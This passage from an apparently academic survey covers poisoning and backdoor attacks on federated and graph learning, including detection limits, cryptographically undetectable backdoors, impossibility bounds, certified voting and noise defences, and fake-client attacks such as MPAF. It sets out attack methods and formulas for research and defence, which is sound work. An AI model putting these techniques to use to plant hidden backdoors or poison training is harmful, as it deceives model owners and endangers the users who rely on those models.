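T-SPEAR and MemFreezing are both untargeted. *Dyn-Backdoor* (2021) describes a backdoor attack on link prediction in changing graphs. It generates triggers with a network that processes sequences, because a static trigger usually fits a changing graph poorly. Lee and colleagues considered attacks on continuous event records understudied, and there is even less evidence on such attacks in federated learning. The experiments on Opt-GDBA, FedShift and FedLSG all used graphs that stay fixed during training, so they don't show whether a false event at one client could persist in the memories of other clients' models.

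## Why these attacks are hard to detect

Many of the detectors described so far did well in their original tests but badly against later attacks, partly because the original tests were weak. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% tested only on MNIST, where even weak defences look good because the task is hard to disrupt, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Better tests would expose more bad detectors, but some obstacles to detection would remain.

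### Private data and hidden updates

A federated server can't inspect the training data for poisoning, as an organisation can with its own dataset. It receives only the clients' updates, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates too. Khan and colleagues found that most defences process individual updates at the server before combining them, so they can't run under secure aggregation in its basic form. The server can still test the joint model, but ordinary test data seldom reveals a backdoor.

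A client can, however, use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its update is true without revealing anything else. For example, if honest updates have a length of about 1, a client could prove that its hidden update has a length of at most 2. If the server averages 100 updates, a malicious client can then move the average by at most 0.02. Length suits this approach because a client can compute it from its own update alone. It can't do this for its Krum score, which depends on the distances between all the updates.

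The proof limits the size of a false update but not its purpose, and the norm-bounded backdoors described earlier are designed to stay under such limits. A client could in principle prove that it followed the whole training procedure correctly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses such proofs for outsourced training and notes that they take considerably more work than the training itself. Even a complete proof would show only that the client trained correctly on some dataset, which could be poisoned.

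### Honest clients who look like attackers

Suppose nine clients submit 0 for a parameter and a tenth submits 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth client is honest and has unusual data, but 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any answer will be off by at least 0.5 in one of these cases.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). Let $\delta$ be the share of malicious clients and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Then no training algorithm can guarantee an error below a fixed multiple of $\delta\zeta^2$. Training for longer doesn't help, because the server lacks the information it would need to do better.

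Servers that filter out unusual updates also exclude honest clients. In a test by Wang and colleagues, an attacker labelled photographs of one airline's planes as trucks, while ten honest clients had correctly labelled photographs of the same airline's planes. The Krum filter never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum selected their updates only when several of them took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra photographs of a different airline's planes. Krum rejected its updates, and the finished model did poorly on those planes.

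The Mimic attack, also by Karimireddy and colleagues, exploits these differences between honest clients. In every round, all the attackers copy the update of the same honest client, so no single update is abnormal. Suppose 20 honest clients are evenly split between +1 and −1, which makes the correct average 0. If five attackers copy a client that submitted +1, the plain average rises only to 0.2, but the median rises to 1 because 15 of the 25 values are +1.

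The proposed remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups called buckets, and applies its usual aggregation rule to the averages. If the server randomly pairs the 25 values in the example, with one left over, most pairs average 0 or cancel each other out, and the median of the averages is 0 about 98% of the time.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST digits with and without bucketing in pairs. Different clients held different digits, and in the tests without attackers, some digits were also much rarer than others. In the Mimic tests, 5 of 25 clients were malicious. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

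| Aggregation | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Three of the four robust rules did badly even without an attacker, because they ignored the clients that held the rare digits. Under Mimic, plain averaging did better than any robust rule used without bucketing. When all clients had similar data, every rule stayed above 90% under the attack.

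Bucketing can increase the share of inputs that attackers contaminate. Five attackers among 25 clients are 20%, but they can contaminate 5 of 13 pairs, or 38%. With buckets of three, they can contaminate five of nine, a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing makes the inputs more alike only on average over the random shuffles, so attackers can do the most damage in an unlucky round. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it and so doesn't depend on a shuffle. In its tests, this method estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did. However, in the experiments in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), Mimic was often the most damaging of five attacks even when the server used bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing.

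A server could look for exact copies of an honest client's update, and attackers may not see that update in time to copy it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues class Mimic among the attacks that rely on eavesdropping or collusion. But attackers could probably get a similar effect by collecting the same narrow kind of data as that client and training on it normally. The server would then receive genuine updates from what looks like a large group of similar users.

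A trusted dataset on the server, as in FLTrust, gives the server evidence that doesn't come from the attackers. In the example with ten clients, it could show that an update of 10 is reasonable. It helps less if it lacks the kind of data the tenth client has, because that client's honest update then looks as wrong as a malicious one.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe an exception to their impossibility result. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all honest gradients shrink toward zero near the end of training, which makes a malicious update easier to spot. They consider this realistic for modern networks. However, their proof also requires the differences between honest gradients to be small relative to the average gradient. If the unspecified constant in the proof is 1 and a tenth of clients are malicious, the typical difference must be less than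 41% of the average gradient's length. Such proofs often set stricter limits than practice requires, but the gradients of clients with very different data could easily differ by more than that.

### Many parameters, each slightly wrong

Even when all honest clients have similar data, a malicious update to a model with many parameters can be far from the average without its distance looking unusual. Suppose honest values for each parameter vary independently with standard deviation σ. Squared differences add up across parameters, so with $d$ parameters an honest update typically lies about $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ from the average, or 1,000σ for a model with a million parameters.

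*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) shows how an attacker can exploit the normal distance between an honest update and the average. A malicious update can match the average in every parameter except one, where it is wrong by 1,000σ, and still be no further from the average than an honest update is. Comparing whole updates by distance therefore gives no basis for rejecting it.

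The attacker can also spread the error across many parameters. In the earlier calculation, with 12 attackers among 50 clients, a shift of 0.34σ per parameter was enough to control the median. Across a million parameters, those shifts add up to a movement of 340σ in one direction. Honest updates vary by only about σ along that direction, so a server that checked it would detect the attack at once, but the server would first have to find it among a million independent directions. Karimireddy and colleagues rule out some earlier methods that search for suspicious directions because their running time grows at least with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For this model, $d^2$ is a trillion.

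Bulyan, introduced in the 2018 paper, is designed to stop the single large error. With $n$ clients, of which $f$ are malicious, it works as follows:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has $n-2f$ updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of those updates and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

Bulyan requires $n\ge4f+3$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers. With 23 clients and 5 attackers, it keeps 13 updates and, for each parameter, averages the three values closest to the median. At most 5 of the 13 updates are malicious, so the median stays within the range of the honest values and the server discards an error of 1,000σ. An attacker can shift any one parameter only by an amount comparable to σ.

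Shifts of that size still add up when made in every parameter, which is how "A Little Is Enough" works. As described earlier, Bulyan did worse than plain averaging against this attack, even though it is designed to tolerate malicious clients if they make up less than a quarter of the total. Baruch and colleagues explain that what matters is the malicious share in Bulyan's second step. With 103 clients and 25 attackers, the first step keeps 53 updates, and if these include all 25 malicious ones, the share rises to 47%. Bulyan's guarantee also assumes that honest clients' data comes from one distribution, so it does not cover Mimic.

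### Drift that looks like an attack

A detector needs a baseline for normal training, but in continual learning, what is normal keeps changing. If a spam filter suddenly gets worse at recognising pharmacy spam, the cause may be a poisoned batch, a new kind of scam or ordinary forgetting. An operator who compares each update with a fixed baseline will get more false alarms as the data changes. If the baseline follows recent updates, an attacker can shift it gradually.

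In federated learning, the server could instead follow each client over time, the defence suggested earlier against small repeated shifts. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, show why this fails when clients take part irregularly. Suppose a detector gives each update a score, and poisoning shifts the average score by $\mu$, while the scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. The number of updates $N$ that it needs from one client is then roughly

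$$N\approx(a+c)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

where $a$ depends on the false alarm rate and $c$ on the chance of missing an attacker. For a 5% false alarm rate, $a$ is 1.96, and for a 10% chance of missing an attacker, $c$ is 1.28. A shift of a third of a standard deviation then requires about 95 updates. A client that takes part in a fifth of the rounds supplies them in 475 rounds. A client that takes part once in 100 rounds needs 9,500, and by then its data may have changed for ordinary reasons.

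Behfar and Mortier propose training several models at once, each on a different random sample of clients, and checking whether they diverge. A change that affects all clients should move the models in a similar way. Malicious clients, by contrast, are unevenly distributed among the samples by chance, so they should push the models apart. After one round with $n$ clients per model and step size $\eta$, the expected squared distance between two models is

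$$\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\left(p(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2+p\,V_m+(1-p)\,V_h\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of malicious clients and $b$ is the shift they add. $V_m$ and $V_h$ are the total variances of malicious and honest updates.

The formula also shows that an attack may increase the distance between models only slightly, or even reduce it. Suppose 20% of clients shift every parameter by 0.34σ. If their updates vary as much as honest ones, the squared distance grows by less than 2%. If they all submit the same update, as in "A Little Is Enough", $V_m$ is zero and the squared distance falls by about 18%. Behfar and Mortier acknowledge in an appendix that coordinated updates with little variance can offset divergence, although their conclusion describes it as inevitable.

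In one simulation, 100 clients trained three small language models on a short list of sentence openings. Detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a poisoned case a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. When clients took part in a fifth of the rounds, detection by comparing models scored about 0.75 to 0.9 on backdoors, while a detector based on past updates fell to about 0.55. The second detector may have been at a disadvantage, because the simulation reduced each update to 128 numbers and filled gaps in a client's history by repeating its last update.

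Comparing models did worse than guessing on attacks that shifted the model slowly, scoring only 0.3 to 0.45. These attacks most resemble drift, but the simulation included no genuine drift, so it does not show whether the method can tell the two apart. Behfar and Mortier also do not study attackers who know about the comparison, which they leave to future work.

### Damage at one node, cause at another

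An operator who finds a wrong prediction for one node in a graph can't assume that the fault lies with that node. In a social network where every account has 100 contacts, for example, if the model averages data across each account's contacts twice, as many as 10,000 other accounts can influence one prediction.

Removing one link at a time to see whether the prediction recovers can implicate the wrong links. In the earlier example, three spammers link to each of a legitimate account's two contacts, which lowers the account's second average to 0.48. Removing any one of the six false links raises the average to about 0.51 and unblocks the account, but removing the account's genuine link to one of its contacts raises it further, to 0.53 or 0.60 depending on the contact. An operator who ranked links by their effect would therefore blame the two genuine contacts first. If the attacker adds a fourth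 spammer to each contact, removing any single false link no longer unblocks the account.

This search can be confined to nodes within two steps, because only they can affect the prediction while the parameters stay fixed. False links added before training, as in Metattack, also change the parameters, so the cause of an error can be in any part of the graph that influenced training. Operators can check links near labelled nodes first. They can also compare the graph with an older copy, but most new links in a growing network are legitimate.

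### Backdoors that are hard to find by computation

The obstacles described so far come from missing or ambiguous evidence, but some backdoors are hard to find even for someone who has the finished model and all its parameters.

Wang and colleagues proved that one version of the detection problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In this version, the defender has the network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input, and must decide whether the two ever differ. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output is wrong only on inputs that solve the puzzle. Deciding whether the network is ever wrong is then as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

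Edge-case backdoors can defeat searches that follow gradients. For example, a network might take 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 and behave wrongly only if their average exceeds 0.75. If each pixel is random, this happens for fewer than one input in $10^{42}$. The network's output is flat everywhere else, so its gradient does not show where to search. (The published proof sketch sets the threshold at 0.5, which about half of all random inputs exceed, but a higher threshold repairs the argument.) The example is artificial, since anyone who tried an all-white image would find the fault.

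Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that are hard to find by design. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client, for instance a loan classifier for a bank. In the first construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A loan applicant who pays the company learns how to change a few insignificant digits of the application so that they form a valid signature, and the model then approves the loan. As long as the signature scheme is secure, someone who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the original. Someone who inspects the model's parameters might find the signature check.

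The second construction withstands inspection of the parameters and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and alters only the random numbers used to set up the model. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). But the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model with a single hidden layer.

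Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended such results to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their method requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. The trainer plants a secret change that barely affects the output when added to any input. Someone could use it to make a recognition system give two very different images almost the same output. Honest and altered models are statistically close, so even unlimited computing power gives a detector only a small advantage over guessing. Finding such pairs of inputs without the secret is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

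Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

These constructions require control over how a model is set up or direct access to its parameters. Someone who only supplies poisoned data has neither, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could be undetectable in this strong sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too.

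Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Neither side did better than chance under this rule.

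This argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them is often the main difficulty. The proof covers reconstructing a known backdoor and doesn't show that a defender can find out whether one exists. In one test, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. The method worked well for backdoors that required up to eight phrases to appear together, but most attempts failed with ten. The proof also excludes model poisoning, where a client submits false parameters directly. Such a client still lacks the power that the cryptographic constructions assume, because the server normally sets up the model and averages the client's update with others.

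NP-hardness describes the worst case, and companies routinely solve large scheduling problems even though scheduling is also NP-hard. The proof by Wang and colleagues also counts any difference from the correct answer as a backdoor, so an ordinary model that makes one mistake would count as backdoored. The proof doesn't show that backdoors planted by typical attackers are among the hard cases, and CHORUS, for example, detected all of the attacker's adapters in its main tests. The cryptographic results are stronger, because almost every backdoor built in the prescribed way is hard to find. A buyer therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing a model from an untrusted trainer, and has to rely on control over the training or on protection that doesn't require detection.

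## What can be proved about harm and protection

Unlike experiments, proofs can cover every attack of a given size. One theorem shows that an attacker can do some harm whatever defence the operator uses. Other proofs guarantee that certain predictions will not change under any attack up to a stated size, even if the operator never finds the attacker.

### Harm that no defence can exclude

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) considers $m$ parties who take turns supplying training data. The attacker picks $k$ of them to corrupt at the start. Each corrupted party must draw its data from a distribution within distance $p$ of its honest one, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than $p$. For example, the attacker can tamper with each corrupted party's message with probability $p$ and otherwise send honest data.

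Take any bad outcome of training, such as a spam filter that blocks one particular firm's invoices. Even without an attack, this happens with some probability $q$, because training depends on which examples the parties happen to supply. The theorem guarantees that some attacker can raise the probability to at least

$$q^{\,1-pk/m}$$

minus an arbitrarily small amount if the attacker's computing time is limited. The increase is at least $(pk/m)\,q\ln(1/q)$, so for a fixed $q$ it is of the order of $pk/m$.

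| Probability without an attack | $pk/m=0.01$ | $pk/m=0.1$ | $pk/m=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 4 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose ten parties each send one example, and the filter fails only if all ten examples are unhelpful. If each is unhelpful with probability 0.741, the filter fails 0.741¹⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. An attacker who fully controls one party can make its example unhelpful, which raises the failure rate to 0.741⁹ ≈ 6.7%. Controlling five parties raises it to 0.741⁵ ≈ 22%.

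No attacker can do better than that in this example, so the general bound can't be improved. The example also shows an error in an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), which gives an increase of $(pk/m)(1-q)$. Under that formula, corrupting one party out of ten would raise the failure rate from 5% to 14.5%.

### Choosing examples by simulation

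The attack behind the theorem uses rejection sampling. When a corrupted party has to send an example, the attacker draws one from that party's honest distribution and simulates the rest of training with random honest data. If the simulated model has the desired fault, the attacker sends the example. Otherwise, the attacker discards it, draws another and runs a new simulation.

Examples that make the fault more likely pass this test more often. The party could have sent any of these examples honestly, so if honest labels are always correct, the attacker's labels are correct too.

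The bound follows from comparing this attacker with one who controls every message. With full control, only training runs that end in the fault occur, and each is $1/q$ times as likely as before, or 20 times for $q=0.05$. An attacker who controls a share $a=pk/m$ of the messages gets at least the factor $(1/q)^a$ on average over all possible choices of $k$ parties. The probability of the fault is then at least $q(1/q)^a=q^{1-a}$. At least one choice of parties does at least as well as the average, and the attacker can use that one.

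The simulations include the server's robust aggregation rule, so the bound holds for any such rule. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker only needs to know how the joint model changes. However, the attacker must be able to generate realistic data for every party and run the whole training procedure many times. With $q=0.05$, the first example takes about 20 simulated training runs on average. If training has made the fault nearly impossible, the search could take extremely long, so the efficient version of the attack stops after a fixed number of tries and sends an ordinary example. For 1,000 messages and a margin of 0.01, the limit in the 2018 proof is about 780 million simulated runs per message.

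### Why the guaranteed harm can be small

The attack in the theorem amplifies a fault that honest training already produces occasionally. If the fault is impossible, $q$ is zero and stays zero. If a defence makes the fault extremely rare, it may remain extremely rare under attack, so Mahloujifar and colleagues see no conflict with proofs that some robust methods work. Honest training is also very unlikely to produce a backdoor with a trigger of the attacker's choice, so the theorem guarantees an attacker little success in planting one.

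The guaranteed effect on average error is even smaller, an increase of at least $\frac{pk}{2m}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the variance of the model's error rate across honest training runs. If the error rate typically varies by two percentage points from run to run and $pk/m$ is 0.1, the guaranteed increase is only 0.002 percentage points.

These figures are the minimum harm an attacker can do, even against the best possible defence. Attacks on particular systems can do far more, as when Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor by sending a single update to a system that simply averaged the updates it received. The theorem rules out perfect protection but doesn't indicate how vulnerable a given system is.

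### Voting among separately trained models

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides one for federated learning by limiting how far a malicious client's influence can spread. The server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by user ID, trains a separate model with each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

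A malicious client can ruin its own group's model but has no effect on the others. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If $n_y$ models vote for the winner and $n_z$ for the runner-up, the answer is safe against

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 100 groups and a vote of 70 to 30, 19 corrupted groups can reduce the lead only to 51 to 49. A twentieth would produce a tie.

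The proof makes no assumption about what malicious clients submit, so it covers both data and model poisoning. It also covers backdoors, in the sense that malicious clients can't change the answer to an input with a trigger. That answer is correct only if models trained by honest clients would ignore the trigger, which they usually do if it is small.

The guarantee is also consistent with the theorem on unavoidable harm, because the theorem's attacker gains from close votes. A vote of 70 to 30 comes from one particular set of honest data. Other honest data might have produced a vote of 52 to 48, which an attacker who controls a few clients could overturn.

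Researchers measure this protection by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system is certified to classify correctly despite a given number of malicious clients. In one test, Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 clients with similar MNIST data into 500 groups. Certified accuracy was 81% against any 100 malicious clients. An input counted only if the correct label led by at least about 200 votes. With heterogeneous data, certified accuracy was 74%.

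The main drawback is that each model learns from less data. With 500 groups, an average group has two clients and about 120 MNIST images. Fewer groups make the individual models more accurate but also reduce the largest attack the certificate can cover. On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues used 20 groups, so even a unanimous vote was safe against only nine or ten malicious clients. An attacker who can register fake accounts could easily exceed that limit.

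Training need not take more work from each client, because each helps train only one model and small groups need fewer rounds. On heterogeneous MNIST data, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients had already reached 73% with the same work per client as training one joint model. Prediction takes more storage and computation, because the system has to store and run 500 models.

An earlier version of the method, in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), draws random groups of clients that can overlap. With 100 clients and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups, so the server trains models for only a sample of them and estimates the vote. Cao and colleagues found that random groups withstood more malicious clients than disjoint ones when there were hundreds of groups. But with the 15 to 20 groups used on two of the datasets, the estimates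 were too imprecise to certify protection against even one malicious client.

### Clipping the model and adding noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids training many models by adding noise to a single one. After each round, the server shrinks the joint model's parameter vector to a length of at most $\rho$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter. It adds no noise to the final model until prediction time, when it makes 1,000 noisy copies and combines their predictions by vote.

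The noise hides small differences between models. If a backdoor shifts one parameter by 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, noisy copies of the clean and backdoored models are almost indistinguishable, so the votes should be about the same. More precisely, two models with parameters $w$ and $w'$ give the same answer if

$$\frac{\lVert w-w'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \le\ -\ln\!\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)$$

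where $p_A$ is the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ the runner-up's. With shares of 70% and 10%, the models can be about $0.8\sigma$ apart. If $\sigma=0.01$, that is a total distance of 0.008 across all parameters.

The proof also uses the noise added during training. Each clean round after the attack multiplies the bound on the left-hand side by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In theory, the effect of any backdoor therefore fades completely with enough clean training. With $\rho=2\sigma$, the factor is 0.954, and less than 1% of the original bound remains after 100 rounds. But even a simple MNIST classifier with 7,850 parameters would then receive a noise vector about 44 times as long as its parameter vector. Cao and colleagues list default settings of $\rho=15$ and $\sigma=0.01$, which make the factor practically 1. In tests by Xie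 and colleagues, more rounds did not let the method certify against larger backdoors, which they attribute to numerical problems.

The guarantee holds only if all the malicious clients attack in the same round by model replacement, train honestly afterwards, and make only limited changes to their training examples. The proof also requires a convex loss, one with no local minima other than the overall minimum, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested the method only on logistic regression, a simple model that meets this condition.

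Cao and colleagues count CRFL's certified accuracy as zero once a single client is malicious, because a malicious client can change its data without limit. CRFL can still weaken attacks that its proof doesn't cover, but this may require a lot of noise. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that, in tests of an attack called F3BA, noise strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

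### Certificates for graphs

The certified defence by Yang and colleagues, who also designed the Opt-GDBA attack, leaves federated training unchanged. To classify a test graph, the defender splits it by a fixed rule into subgraphs that share no nodes or links, classifies each with the joint model and takes a majority vote. A small trigger can affect only a limited number of subgraphs. If 30 subgraphs vote 22 to 8, for example, a trigger that reaches six of them can narrow the vote only to 16 to 14, which leaves the classification unchanged.

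The certificate covers triggers of any shape in any position. For triggers that change up to 20 nodes and links in total, certified accuracy was close to normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. The certified success rate of Opt-GDBA was zero on all six datasets, and Yang and colleagues conclude from this that their defence fully stops the attack.

This certificate applies to changes in the test graph, whereas FLCert's applies to changes in training. If poisoning has made the model misclassify a graph that has no trigger, the vote may preserve the error. But the certificate should also cover attacks that search the finished model for effective inputs, as FedShift does in its second stage, if they change few enough nodes.

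Certificates for models that classify single nodes work differently, because poisoned features or labels affect the training itself. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, certify predictions when an attacker can change the features of some nodes by up to a set amount. Retraining on every possible combination of changes is impossible. They instead use the fact that a very wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares each node with the labelled ones. With two classes, the prediction for node $t$ is the sign of

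$$\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, $y_i$ is a label of +1 or −1, $Q_{ti}$ measures the similarity between nodes $t$ and $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight set by training. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. The limit on feature changes gives a lower and an upper bound for every similarity.
2. A set of equations and inequalities that the best weights must satisfy replaces the training run. This turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary optimisation problem.
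3. A solver looks for the similarities and weights within these limits that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If the sign can't change, the prediction is safe.

The bounds on the similarities may include combinations that no attacker could produce, so the method can fail to certify a prediction that is safe. The problem it must solve also grows with the number of labelled nodes, which limits the method to tasks with few labels. A real network whose narrowest layer has $h$ neurons matches the support vector machine only approximately, with an error of order $\ln h/\sqrt h$. Increasing $h$ from 1,000 to a million shrinks this error bound only about sixteenfold.

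*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies the same theory of wide networks to flipped labels. It cites a result in which flipping one label lowered a graph model's accuracy by over 17% on a small version of Cora-ML. Flipping labels doesn't change the similarities between nodes, which is probably why this certificate can be exact while the one for features relies on bounds.

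Neither certificate covers false links, which Nettack and Metattack mainly use. An overview by Gosch and colleagues lists one certificate for injected nodes, but it comes from randomised voting and holds only with high probability.

### The price in accuracy

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data. The table shows accuracy without an attack.

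| Method | Accuracy (%) | What its theory covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 86.6 | Nothing |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 | Nothing established |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | Whether training converges |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | Whether training converges |
| Median | 84.2 | Whether training converges |
| Voting ensemble | 74.2 | Individual predictions |
| CRFL | 64.1 | Individual predictions, against a narrow kind of attack |

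The voting ensemble lowers accuracy by 12.4 points and CRFL by 22.5, even if nobody attacks. Label flipping reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by much less in the CIFAR-10 tests by Sun and colleagues, though stronger attacks do more damage. Certified accuracy under attack can also be much lower than the figures in the table, because it counts only predictions with a large enough lead.

In tests against known attacks, Cao and colleagues' ensemble did better than a single joint model when many clients were malicious, but about the same or worse when few or none were. With FLTrust as the aggregation rule, both withstood the attacks, so an operator who has a suitable root dataset may gain little in practice from the ensemble's vote. The certificate's advantage is that it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

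### No established certificate for continual learning

Comparable certificates for continual learning appear to be missing. The 2024 overview by Gosch and colleagues lists 16 methods for certifying models against poisoning or backdoors, including their own, and none is designed for a model that keeps training on new tasks. The list is a selection, so such a method may still exist.

Voting could in principle carry over to continual learning, because the argument doesn't depend on how each model learns. An operator could permanently assign every data supplier to one of 100 groups and update one model per group. A malicious supplier could then damage only one model, even with poison that takes effect many updates later. But corrupted groups would accumulate over the system's life. If an attacker corrupted one new group each month, a 70-to-30 vote would be safe for only 19 months. Each model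 would also forget old tasks and have only about a hundredth of the data to learn new ones, so the lead before any attack would probably be smaller too.

CRFL's approach suits continual learning less well, because its proof relies on the effect of an attack fading during later clean training. Continual learning methods are designed to preserve what the model learned earlier, and the experiments with elastic weight consolidation showed that this can include a backdoor.

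## How large the threat is in practice

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients, often 10% to 40%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for a system like Google's phone keyboard. The keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of the clients.

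An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their built-in protections, but 250 million of them would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead infect other people's phones, but would have to stay hidden from malware checks. Either way, the attacker needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms. An insider at the app's developer might reach a tenth of clients or more, but could probably corrupt the server as well.

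Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically tamper with the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or submit false updates from up to 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real attackers. For the keyboard, 0.01% of clients is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy.

### What a tiny share of attackers can do

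The table shows the accuracy the simulated systems reached with plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% submit false updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the loss was at most one point at these shares. It mostly stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Norm bounding takes little more computation than averaging, so Shejwalkar and colleagues question the need for more elaborate rules. Capping the number of examples per client also works well against data poisoning. The data poisoners in their experiments used at least 20,000 examples each, while an average FEMNIST client had about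 20.

The exact figures are uncertain. A later part of the paper gives FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for false updates, rather than the earlier 2 and 10. The simulations also had far fewer clients than a real keyboard app. 0.01% of clients would be three or four of the 34,000 in the FEMNIST test and less than one of the 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 test.

The results for plain averaging also depend on how the study measures damage. It compares the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack. Under plain averaging, a single enormous update can ruin the model, so the accuracy in the table may be that of the model before the first malicious update. An operator who saves every version could restore that model, but training would fail again the next time the server picked a malicious client.

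How soon that happens depends on the number of clients per round. In the FEMNIST test, the server picked 50 clients per round, so if 0.01% of clients were attackers, only one round in 200 would include one. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. Their case for large systems is therefore convincing with norm bounding but much weaker without it. However, according to the same paper, deployed systems at the time used only plain averaging.

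### Fake clients

The cost argument assumes that the attacker has to take over real phones. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker can register fake ones, since free software can imitate many phones on one computer. These fake clients have no real training data and know only the joint model that the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client submits

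$$g=\lambda\,(w'-w^t)$$

where $w^t$ is the current joint model and $\lambda$ is a large number. As in PoisonedFL, the pushes add up from round to round.

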